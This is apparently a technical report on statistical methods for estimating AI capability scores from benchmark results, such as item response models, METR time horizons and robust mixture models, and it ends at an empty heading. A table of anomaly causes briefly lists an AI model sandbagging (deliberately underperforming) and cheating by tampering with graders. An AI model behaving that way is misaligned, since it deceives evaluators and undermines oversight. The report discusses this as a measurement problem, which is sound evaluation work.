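# Outlier-Robust Estimates of AI Model Capability and the Failures They Can Hide

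## How a capability score is estimated from evaluation runs

An AI evaluation is a set of questions or tasks that researchers give an AI model to find out what it can do. A large evaluation yields thousands of results, which evaluators usually condense into one number to compare models, track progress over the years, and sometimes judge whether a model has become capable enough to be dangerous. Outlier-robust estimation is a family of statistical methods that limit how far a few surprising results can move that number. These methods are a particular worry in AI evaluation because a surprising result may come from a broken test or may be the first visible sign of something the model really does, and evaluators cannot tell which from the arithmetic alone.

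An *item* is one question or task, a *run* is one attempt by a model at one item, and a *capability score* is an estimate of the ability underlying a model's results. The score is estimated from a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a pass or fail in each cell. Truong and Koyejo (2025) call this table the response matrix in their Stanford textbook, *AI Measurement Science*. Their matrix for SWE-bench, a test in which AI agents repair faults in real software, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Each row in that matrix is a model paired with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, so its results depend partly on the scaffold. The table below is a small invented example.

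| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Percentage | Estimated ability θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty b | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Discrimination a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | | |
| Model A | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 60% | 0.47 |
| Model B | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | 60% | 1.10 |
| Model C | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail | 60% | 1.10 |

Every model here passes three items out of five, so a plain percentage puts them level. The ability estimates put B and C well above A. The difference comes from the two rows of numbers at the top. An item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing it. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success changes with ability. Together with the model's ability, θ, they give the probability of a pass:

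$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

This is the two-parameter logistic model, the best known of the *item response models*, formulas that psychologists developed for human exams. (In this report, "model" on its own means an AI model, and the statistical kind is always called an "item response model" or a "fitted model".) Item 4, for example, has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. A model of ability 0.5 has a 27% chance of passing it, and a model of ability 1.5 has a 73% chance. If the discrimination were 1, those chances would be 38% and 62%, and an evaluator would learn less from a pass about which of the two models had produced it.

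### Likelihood

To estimate ability, an evaluator uses the formula to find the ability that makes the observed results most probable. If Model B's ability were 1, its chance of passing item 1 would be 0.98, of passing item 2 0.88, of failing item 3 0.27, of passing item 4 0.50, and of failing item 5 0.88. Multiplying these five numbers gives about 0.102, which is the *likelihood* of an ability of 1, meaning the probability that a model with that ability would produce exactly B's results. The same calculation gives 0.041 for an ability of 0 and 0.050 for an ability of 2, so 1 fits best of the three. A computer search over all values finds that the likelihood peaks at 1.10, which is the *maximum likelihood* estimate. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, once ability is fixed, a result on one item carries no information about the result on another, as Partchev (2004) explains in *A visual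 guide to item response theory*.

Partchev also notes that, at the maximum likelihood estimate, the passes predicted by the formula and the model's actual passes have the same total when each item is weighted by its discrimination. In the table, Model A's three passes total 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while Model B's total 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, as do Model C's. Because the item parameters are fixed and every model faces the same five items, a model's score depends only on the discrimination of the items it passes. Model B's higher score is therefore not due to the difficulty of item 4.

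If all items had the same discrimination, the number of passes would be enough to estimate capability. Truong and Koyejo prove this for the Rasch model, which is the formula above with every a set to 1, and conclude that anyone who reports a plain average tacitly assumes the model holds. The dispute over what to do with items that do not fit the model is much older than AI evaluation. Followers of Georg Rasch, the Danish mathematician behind the model, hold that such items measure something else and should be removed. The opposing school keeps them and estimates a separate discrimination for each item.

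The values of a and b are estimated from the results of other models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used 102 language models, a small sample by the standards of human exams. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that item estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large samples of people, and that rerunning the same model may reduce noise but does not solve this problem because it adds no new test-takers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* also notes that items no model in the original group passed all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the fit cannot rank them when a stronger model is tested.

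### The same curve for items, benchmarks and long tasks

The gap between percentage and ability also appears in real data on single items. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) fitted a close relative of the formula to more than 3,000 language models. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, two models each got 83.3% of the items right, but their ability estimates were 1.2 and 0.6. The higher-rated model had done better on the harder items, which were also better at separating strong models from weak ones. Between 23% and 31% of models moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Ten places is a short distance in a list of 3,000, and the two measures correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 on the benchmarks where Li and colleagues compared them. Still, the changes in rank were not just noise. When the team split a benchmark's items at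 random and ranked the models on each half, the two ability rankings agreed more closely than the two accuracy rankings did. The agreement was 0.981 against 0.943 on WinoGrande, though the difference was much smaller on HellaSwag, another commonsense test, at 0.996 against 0.994. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that average accuracy and estimated ability rest on different theories of what a capability is, and that evaluators should declare which one they are using.

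The same logistic curve can be applied to whole benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges scores from many benchmarks into one scale. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a benchmark's difficulty and slope replace an item's b and a, a percentage score replaces a pass or fail, and each benchmark gets a noise term. The steeper the slope, the fewer index points a model needs to raise its expected score by a given amount. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index, but going from an expected score of 20% to one of 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's position is relative to those two. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 161.7 in Epoch AI's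 list of frontier models, with an interval from about 159 to 165. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that no single number can fully capture a model's capabilities, but they chose one for simplicity and found that it worked tolerably well.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, puts tasks in order by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks, skilled contractors attempt the task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then gets six runs per task, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures against human time. In symbols,

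$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where t is the human completion time, β is a slope that belongs to the agent, and h is the agent's 50% *time horizon*, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The logarithm of t does the work of b, and the logarithm of h does the work of θ. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, calls this an inversion of item response theory, because difficulty goes in as a known quantity instead of coming out of the fit.

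Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent even chance of success, six runs on one task would all fail only once in 64 times, so some two-hour tasks are evidently much harder for GPT-5 than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) therefore gives each task its own difficulty, which human time and the task's family predict only in part. It also gives less weight to repeated runs of one agent on one task, because they carry overlapping information. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March, METR (2026) noted that analysis choices were starting to matter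 more.

### Anomalous results

Model C in the miniature table has the same estimated ability as Model B, even though it failed the easiest item and passed three harder ones. At an ability of 1.10, the chance of failing item 1, the easiest, is 1.6%, while the chance of failing item 3, as B did, is 25%. C's overall pattern of results is twenty times less probable than B's.

C's failure on item 1 is an example of an *anomalous result*, which is a result to which the fitted model assigned a very low probability, whatever the cause. There is no natural cutoff for "very low", so users have to choose one. Some anomalies will also occur by chance. Of 10,000 results that each had a 99% chance of being a pass, about 100 should be fails even if the formula is exactly right and nothing has gone wrong.

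An anomalous result can be an unexpected failure, like C's, or an unexpected success. For example, a model of ability −0.5 has only a 0.7% chance of passing item 5, so a pass would be anomalous. But if item 5 is a multiple-choice question with four options, evaluators often add a third item parameter, a floor for lucky guesses. With a floor of 25%, the chance of that same pass rises to about 26%, and it is no longer anomalous. Whether a result is anomalous therefore depends on the formula and the estimate of ability, and a poor formula will produce many anomalies.

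It also matters whether the anomaly is a single run, an item or a whole benchmark score. A run is anomalous when, for example, an agent passes a task five times and fails the sixth. An item is anomalous when all six runs fail on a task that ought to be easy, or when strong models fail a question that weak ones pass. Six such failures are better treated as one anomaly in the item than as six separate anomalies. For whole benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code than for images. If so, nothing was wrong with either benchmark, and the misfit came from using one number to summarise uneven abilities.

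Evaluators run into the other causes in the ordinary course of their work. METR restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks, and human reviewers check for runs in which the agent gamed the grader. When it revised its task suite in January, METR (2026) changed or removed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, because agents could easily game them, or because the scoring code had errors. Truong and Koyejo describe wrong answer keys in well-known benchmarks, and a grader that rejected a correct "7" over a dollar sign and two decimal places. The main possibilities are these:

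| Cause | What happens | Usual surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key or grader | The evaluation marks a right answer wrong, or a wrong one right | Failure, sometimes success |
| Broken environment | The task's files, tools or instructions make a pass impossible, or far too easy | Either |
| Infrastructure error | The system that runs the task crashes or cuts the run short | Failure |
| Contamination | The model met the item or its answer during training | Success |
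| Cheating | The model gets a pass without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the grader | Success |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately underperforms | Failure |
| Rare real failure | The model goes wrong on something it nearly always gets right | Failure |

An item with a wrong answer key, grader or environment is a *faulty item*, and its results are an inaccurate record of what the model did. A *real failure* is an anomalous result that the model's own behaviour produced and could produce again. Both appear in the response matrix as a fail where the formula predicted a pass, so a method that uses only the matrix and gives less weight to improbable results will treat them the same way. Anyone who wants a robust score therefore has to decide which of these results the score should ignore.

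## How a few surprising results distort an ordinary estimate

In a maximum likelihood estimate, some results pull the estimated ability up, others pull it down, and the estimate lies where the pulls cancel. The formula for P determines the size of each pull.

Write x = 1 for a pass and x = 0 for a fail. The likelihood is a product of probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and both peak at the same ability. One result adds x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P) to that sum. When ability rises a little, P rises at the rate aP(1 − P), so the result's term changes at the rate

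$$\left(\frac{x}{P} - \frac{1-x}{1-P}\right) aP(1-P) = a(x - P)$$

This is the result's contribution to the likelihood equation. At the maximum likelihood estimate, the contributions of all the results add up to zero:

$$\sum_i a_i (x_i - P_i) = 0$$

Rearranged, this is the equality between actual and predicted passes that Partchev pointed out.

A pass contributes a(1 − P) and a fail contributes −aP. If a model has a 99% chance of passing an item (P = 0.99) with a discrimination of 1 (a = 1), a pass pulls the estimate up by 0.01 and a fail pulls it down by 0.99. A fail therefore pulls hardest when P is close to 1, meaning the item is easy for the model, and a is large. On an easy item, a larger a also brings P closer to 1. Unexpected passes pull the estimate up in the same way.

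An item's difficulty matters when it is added to a test. Difficulty made no difference to the scores of Models B and C in the miniature table because both models took the same items. A pass on a very easy item adds almost nothing, so an evaluator can include a hundred such items without helping the model, but a single fail on one of them counts nearly in full.

### One failure among 21 items

Suppose a model passes 15 of 20 items, each with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The contributions cancel when P is 0.75, which gives an ability of 1.10. Suppose the model then fails one more item that is much easier (b = −4) and more discriminating (a = 2). This failure contributes almost exactly −2, so for the contributions to cancel again, the predicted passes on the other 20 items must fall from 15 to 13. That means a P of 0.65 and an ability of about 0.62, the same estimate the model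 would get if it had taken only the original 20 items and passed 13.

The table compares this with failing some other 21st item.

| Extra failed item | Chance of failing it at θ = 1.10 | Contribution at θ = 1.10 | New θ | Predicted pass rate on the other 20 items | Plain percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1.10 | 75% | 75% |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 25% | −0.75 | 0.92 | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| a = 1, b = −4 | 0.6% | −0.99 | 0.85 | 70% | 71.4% |
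| a = 2, b = 0 | 10% | −1.80 | 0.71 | 67% | 71.4% |
| a = 2, b = −4 | 0.004% | −2.00 | 0.62 | 65% | 71.4% |

Most of the extra pull in the last row comes from the higher discrimination. Easiness raises the pull only from 0.75 to 0.99 when a is 1, and from 1.80 to 2.00 when a is 2.

The new estimate also does little to explain the failure. At an ability of 1.10, the chance of failing the easy item was about 1 in 27,000. At 0.62 it is still only about 1 in 10,000, and the other 20 results have become 37% less probable. The ordinary likelihood has no term for results unrelated to ability, such as a crashed run, so it can make the failure more probable only by lowering the ability. A robust mixture adds such a term, and its estimate hardly changes.

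### Why a percentage moves less

The plain percentage fell from 75% to 71.4%, and it would have fallen by the same amount whichever item the model had failed. The most that one new result can move a percentage depends only on the number of results, and for a 21st result it is 4.8 points.

A fitted score has no such common limit. One result can contribute at most its item's discrimination, a, which can be large. If the easy item had a discrimination of 5, failing it would cancel five passes and bring the estimate down to 0, the ability of a model that passes half of the ordinary items. The pull also doesn't weaken as a result becomes less believable. A failure with a probability of one in a billion pulls the estimate very slightly harder than one with a probability of one in a thousand, although the less likely failure is much better evidence that something went wrong with the test.

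How far the estimate moves also depends on how tightly the other results constrain it. Suppose the model had passed 19 of the 20 ordinary items, for an ability of 2.94. The same failure would lower the estimate to 1.73, a fall of 1.21 instead of 0.48, because near the top of the curve a large change in ability changes P only a little. If the model had passed all 20, it would have no finite estimate, because the curve reaches 100% only at infinite ability. Failing the easy item would then bring the estimate to 2.20. Perfect scores cause a related problem for the Epoch Capabilities Index. Tim H found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) that the index depends on how Epoch AI trims scores of 100%.

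The percentage is steady because it ignores which items a model passed, which is the information a curve is fitted to use. Its steadiness therefore doesn't make it a better measure of ability.

### METR's short-task experiment

METR's time horizon curve has two free quantities, the horizon h and the slope β, whereas the invented example has only the model's ability. In METR's curve, surprising failures can raise the 50% horizon. In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its horizons depend on the analysis. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes or less. To see how much those failures mattered, METR edited the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon of any model it had measured, so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The edited record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from about 12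 hours to 9. The 80% horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed four times in five, nearly doubled to just over 2 hours.

A logistic curve steep enough to follow a model's decline on long tasks predicts near-certain success on very short ones. METR remarks that a success rate of 90% on tasks where the curve predicted 99.9% is enough to affect the likelihood substantially. If a model passes nine of ten short tasks, a curve that predicts 90% makes that record 39 times more probable than a curve that predicts 99.9%. With ten failures in a hundred tasks, the factor is about 10<sup>16</sup>. This gain outweighs a moderately worse fit on the long tasks, so the maximum likelihood fit has a shallower slope.

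The likelihood equation for the slope shows why short tasks have so much influence on it. Differentiating with respect to β instead of ability gives each result a contribution of

$$(\log h - \log t)(x - P)$$

The first factor is the distance between the task's length and the horizon, on a logarithmic scale. This distance has no upper limit. With a horizon of 12 hours, a failed five-minute task pulls on the slope about eleven times as hard as a failed six-hour task.

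A shallower slope then moves the horizon. The likelihood equation for h still requires total predicted successes to equal total actual successes (METR weights the tasks, but the balance is the same). The flattened curve falls below the model's real record on tasks of middling length, so it must lie above the record somewhere else to keep the totals equal. For a strong model, that happens on the longest tasks. The point where the curve crosses 50% therefore moves toward longer tasks, while the 80% point, which is on the shorter side, moves toward even shorter ones. METR's suite contained no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there were no failures beyond that length to lower the curve at the long end.

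The horizons are enough to reconstruct both curves approximately. The 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes in the original fit, and the table uses 2 hours for the edited fit.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, edited results |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 88% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

Removing failures on tasks of a few minutes lowered the predicted success on 30-hour tasks by about a third. METR also found that leaving out all 66 of its very short tasks changed horizons by less than 10%, so the failures that caused most of the drop were probably on tasks of between one and 15 minutes.

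A mistake in METR's code had already caused the same flattening. Until 3 March, the fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve somewhat too shallow. A curve pivots around the middle of the data as it flattens, so 50% horizons below the middle get shorter and those above it get longer. The penalty therefore tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. It also lowered 80% horizons for all models. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

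The 9-hour figure was not necessarily right. METR edited the data to test the method, and if Opus 4.6 really does fail some five-minute tasks, an evaluator should not delete those failures. The problem is that a figure readers take to describe half-day tasks depended on results from tasks of a few minutes. The 3-hour shift was also small compared with the other uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours and says she does not take the specific number literally. But that interval mostly reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite, whereas flattening pushes the strongest models' horizons in one direction, and adding more tasks of the same lengths would not correct it.

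Horizons at higher success rates are even easier to distort. METR (2026) explained in January that it does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty. If faulty tasks limited every model's success rate to 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero, however capable the model was.

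### When the distortion is large

A single surprising result has little effect in a large evaluation. If the model in the worked example had passed 750 of 1,000 ordinary items instead of 15 of 20, failing the easy item would have lowered its estimated ability only from 1.10 to 1.09. But the effect does not shrink if the share of surprising results stays the same. Adding fifty such failures to the 1,000 items brings the estimate back down to 0.62, so a longer test with the same proportion of faulty items gives a more precise estimate that is still wrong.

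A few results can also distort an estimate when a test has many items but few in the relevant part of the range. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the original version of METR's suite, points out that only 14 tasks took people between 1 and 4 hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. In the essay's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of 1 to 2 hours, but its fitted 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it passed none of the tasks of 2 to 4 hours, which lowered the fitted curve. By the essay's count, there were six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, so a weakness in one subject could look like a general inability to do long tasks.

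Surprising successes can shift an estimate as much as surprising failures. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. METR traced the difference almost entirely to tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one task that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had always failed, and on three others the success rate rose from 50% or less to 86% or more. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. If they are, the estimate moved because of a real capability, and a method that discounted those results would have hidden it.

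Repeated runs make an evaluation look larger than it is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that in METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task were all passes or all fails, whereas a fit that treats the runs as independent predicts about 60%. If a task is broken, six runs will usually produce six failures. In the worked example, counting six failed runs on the easy item as separate results would lower the ability estimate from 1.10 to about −1.7. A model with that ability would be expected to pass three of the 20 ordinary items, but this model passed 15. METR's fit avoids this problem by using each task's success rate once, however many times the task was run.

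Distortion is also larger when evaluators let the slope vary freely from model to model, because a handful of failures on short tasks can then flatten one model's curve. If all models share a slope, those failures have to outweigh the other models' results to have the same effect. A shared slope also predicted unseen results better in METR's tests. Item response models have a similar weakness when evaluators estimate a and b from the same table as the abilities. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) warns that aberrant responses can then compromise the whole analysis. The damage is partly self-limiting. If a wrong answer key makes many strong models fail an item that weak models pass, the item's estimated discrimination falls, which reduces its influence on the ability estimates. But a single model's odd failure on an otherwise well-behaved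 item leaves the discrimination high, so refitting the items will not always fix the problem.

Finally, a few surprising results distort the estimate most when a model is near the edge of the task range. When METR edited the short-task results of other models in the same way, none of their 50% horizons fell substantially, and METR thinks this is because only Opus 4.6 was so close to the end of the suite. Longer tasks should help, since failures on them would make the right-hand end of the curve more certain. METR added some in November, in the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), people would need far longer for the new tasks than for the original ones. However, long tasks can also introduce errors.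 The suite that METR used for Opus 4.6 had few of them, and as Cotra notes, METR more often had to guess how long they would take people.

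## How a robust mixture reduces the weight of surprising results

A robust mixture assumes that the capability model produced most results and that something else produced a small share, so ability doesn't have to account for every result, as it does under the ordinary likelihood.

The idea comes from the statistician Peter Huber. In 1964 he considered measurements that follow a normal curve except for a fraction ε that contain gross errors. He wrote their distribution as

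$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi + \varepsilon H$$

where Φ is the normal curve and H is the distribution of the bad measurements, which he left unspecified. Statisticians call this the *contamination model*. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber with the first general mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to be approximately valid.

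Gross errors in a measurement often lie far from the other values, but a pass or a fail cannot lie far from anything. As Welz (2026) explains in *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data*, an outlier in categorical data shows up only as a mismatch between how often an outcome occurs and how often the model predicts it. Welz credits Ruckstuhl and Welsh with adapting Huber's formula to such data. With only two outcomes, H reduces to a single number, the chance that an outlier result is a pass. Huber could leave H open, but anyone who wants to calculate a likelihood has to choose that number. The simplest choice is a coin flip:

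$$P^* = (1-\varepsilon)P + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

Here P is the chance of a pass from the item response model, as before, and ε is the *outlier share*, the fraction of results that the evaluator assigns in advance to the outlier component. With ε = 0.02, the predicted chance of a pass stays between 1% and 99%, however easy or hard the item is.

### The weight of a failure

A failure used to add log(1 − P) to the log-likelihood. In the mixture it adds log(1 − P\*), and 1 − P\* equals (1 − ε)(1 − P) + ε/2. As ability rises, P\* rises at (1 − ε) times the rate of P, which was aP(1 − P). The failure's contribution to the likelihood equation is therefore

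$$-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,aP(1-P)}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-P)+\varepsilon/2} = -aP \cdot w, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-P)}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-P)+\varepsilon/2}$$

The ordinary contribution was −aP, so the mixture multiplies it by w, the *weight*.

The weight is also the probability that a failure came from the capability model rather than from an outlier. A failure can happen in two ways. Either the capability model produced the result and the AI model failed, which has probability (1 − ε)(1 − P), or the result was an outlier and the coin came up "fail", which has probability ε/2. The weight is the first probability divided by the sum of the two.

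Suppose a model attempts 10,000 items and the item response model gives it a 99% chance of success on each. With ε = 0.02, the mixture treats 2% of results as coin flips. About 9,800 results then come from the item response model and include 98 failures, while the other 200 are coin flips and include 100 failures. So 98 of the 198 failures, or 49%, come from the item response model, and each failure keeps 49% of its ordinary influence.

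| Chance of passing, P | Ordinary pull of a failure (a = 1) | Weight (ε = 0.02) | Pull in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the ordinary fit, a failure lowers the ability estimate more the easier the item is. In the mixture, this effect is largest when P is about 0.91 and falls towards zero as P rises further, so the mixture discounts failures on the easiest items most. Unexpected passes follow the same formula with P and 1 − P swapped, so a pass that had a 1% chance also keeps 49% of its influence. Older robust methods, such as Huber and biweight weights, also reduce the influence of surprising results, but they set the weight by a fixed rule instead of deriving it from a second explanation of the result.

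"Easy" here means easy for the model in question. On an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a failure keeps 96% of its influence if the model's ability is 0.5, but only 3% if its ability is 4. As AI models improve, the mixture therefore discounts more of their failures, even if the items never change.

### The 20-item example

In the worked example, a model passed 15 of 20 items with a difficulty of 0 and then failed one very easy item (a = 2, b = −4). The calculation below applies the mixture to all the items, with ε = 0.02.

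Without the easy item, the likelihood peaks where P\* is 0.75, which makes P about 0.755 and the ability 1.126. This is slightly above the ordinary 1.10 because the mixture attributes a few of the failures to coin flips. Including the failed easy item lowers the estimate by 0.002, to 1.124, compared with a drop of 0.48 in the ordinary fit. The effect is smaller because the failure has a weight of about 0.003, which reduces its pull from 2 to about 0.007.

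The small upward shift affects every model with a pass rate above one half, so evaluators should not compare one model's robust score with another's ordinary score.

### One-sided mixtures

Mixing in a coin flip raises the chance of a pass on any item that the model would probably fail. Jian, Dai and Deng (2021), in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, object to an equivalent formula for human exams, in which carelessness reverses a small share of answers. With a carelessness rate of 5%, a 40% chance of answering correctly would rise to 41%, which they call illogical. The formula is illogical as a description of carelessness, but the objection has less force in AI evaluation, where a broken grader or a leaked answer can turn a fail into a pass.

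An evaluator who expects outliers to be failures can replace the coin flip with a component that always fails, which gives P\* = (1 − ε)P. METR tried this on its time horizon data with ε = 0.005 and called it a "reliability ceiling", because the predicted chance of success cannot exceed 99.5%, however short the task. In the weight formula, ε replaces ε/2, and a failure keeps 67% of its influence when P is 0.99 and 17% when P is 0.999. The outlier component never produces a pass, so a pass keeps all of its influence, however surprising it is.

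The floor for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items is also a mixture, but its outlier component always passes. With a 25% floor, the weak model's surprising pass on item 5 of the miniature table keeps only 2% of its influence.

| Outlier component | Formula | Weight of a failure that had a 1% chance | Weight of a pass that had a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, ε = 0.02 | P\* = 0.98P + 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
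| Always fails, ε = 0.005 | P\* = 0.995P | 0.67 | 1 |
| Always passes, ε = 0.25 | P\* = 0.75P + 0.25 | 1 | 0.03 |

In a safety evaluation, the worrying result may be one unexpected success at a dangerous task. A coin-flip mixture discounts that success, while a reliability ceiling gives it full weight, even if it came from cheating or contamination.

Psychologists call the version with both a floor and a ceiling the four-parameter logistic model. Barton and Lord (1981) added the ceiling in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*. The ceiling improved the likelihood in only two of four data sets and barely changed the students' ability estimates. According to Jian and colleagues, research on the model then stalled for a quarter of a century.

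Interest in a ceiling revived partly because of adaptive tests, which choose each question based on earlier answers. Jian and colleagues describe simulations in which strong students who missed the first two questions recovered faster when the formula had a ceiling. A critic replied that very able people rarely make such errors, and that the supposed bias came from selective analysis. Both sides could be right, since a ceiling makes little difference to the average test-taker but a large one to the few who miss an easy question.

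### Choosing the outlier share

The choice of ε settles how improbable a result must be before the mixture discounts it heavily. With a coin flip, a failure keeps half its influence when its chance under the capability model is about ε/2. If ε is 0.02, that chance is about 1%, and if ε is 0.002, it is about 0.1%. The worked example gives these estimates for different values:

| Outlier share ε | Ability without the failed easy item | Ability with it |
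|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fit) | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.0002 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.002 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 0.02 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

Even a share of 0.0002 removes more than half of the damage, and the exact value hardly matters between 0.002 and 0.02. A very large share, such as 0.2, causes a different problem because the mixture treats so many ordinary failures as coin flips that it overestimates the model's capability.

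Evaluators often choose ε by judgement. Jian and colleagues treat one careless error in 100 items as a low rate and one in 33 as a high rate, but acknowledge that the true rate is hard to identify. METR based its 0.995 on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100, and said it had not considered the choice carefully. There is no strong reason to expect AI agents to fail such tasks as often as people do.

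The alternative is to estimate ε along with ability, but one model's results are rarely enough to do this. In the 21-item example, the likelihood is highest at an outlier share of 57% and an infinite ability, which would mean that the model can do everything and more than half of its results are coin flips. This absurd estimate arises because 20 of the items have the same difficulty, so a 75% pass rate on them could reflect moderate ability or high ability with many coin flips. Items of widely varying difficulty help separate the two explanations, because coin flips cause failures at the same rate even on the easiest items.

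Estimating a separate ceiling for every item is even harder. Land and Bikel (2026) did this in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, using the answers of 114 AI models to about 19,000 items. Most of the estimated ceilings (12,357) were above 0.999, while 151 were below 0.001. A low ceiling could also have several causes, including a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question, or an item too hard for even the best models.

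Evaluators can also cap ε or use one value for all models and items. Both are sensible precautions when data are scarce, but they can distort the other estimates. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*. They trained 17 rats to judge whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. Rats sometimes get even the easiest judgements wrong, and psychologists call these errors *lapses*. When the team forced the lapse rate to be the same for all three kinds of trial, or capped it at 10%, the rats appeared to combine sight and sound better than is theoretically possible. When the team let the rates differ, the estimates were 6% for clicks and flashes together, 17% for flashes alone and 21% for clicks alone, and the rats no longer appeared to exceed the theoretical limit. An evaluator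 who uses the same ε for coding tasks and image questions could make a similar mistake.

### Computing the fit

The weights depend on ability, and the ability estimate depends on the weights. *Expectation-maximisation* deals with this by alternating between them. It starts from a provisional ability, calculates the weight of every result, and solves the ordinary likelihood equation with each contribution multiplied by its weight:

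$$\sum_i w_i\, a_i (x_i - P_i) = 0$$

The solution becomes the new provisional ability, and the cycle repeats until the estimate stops changing. No cycle can lower the likelihood. In the worked example, which starts from the ordinary estimate of 0.62, the first cycle gives the failed easy item a weight of 0.009 and raises the estimate to 1.11. The second cycle raises it to 1.12. If ε is unknown, each cycle also replaces it with the average of 1 − w over all results. Test designers already use expectation-maximisation to estimate item parameters, so the mixture is a modest addition to existing software.

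Bayesian sampling instead gives each result a hidden switch, which is on if the result is an outlier. Bak and Pillow (2018) describe such a model in *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* and apply it to data from monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. A monkey's choice depends on what it saw unless the switch is on, which happens with a small probability on each trial. The choice then comes from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the stimulus. A computer draws thousands of plausible combinations of the unknown quantities, and the spread of the draws gives their uncertainty. This benefits an evaluator by providing an interval for ability that includes uncertainty about ε and about which results are outliers.

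Öztürk and Karabatsos built an item response model with a similar switch for every response. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* lists the drawbacks of this approach: many more quantities to estimate, heavy computation, and results that can depend on the analyst's prior assumptions.

### When the mixture breaks down

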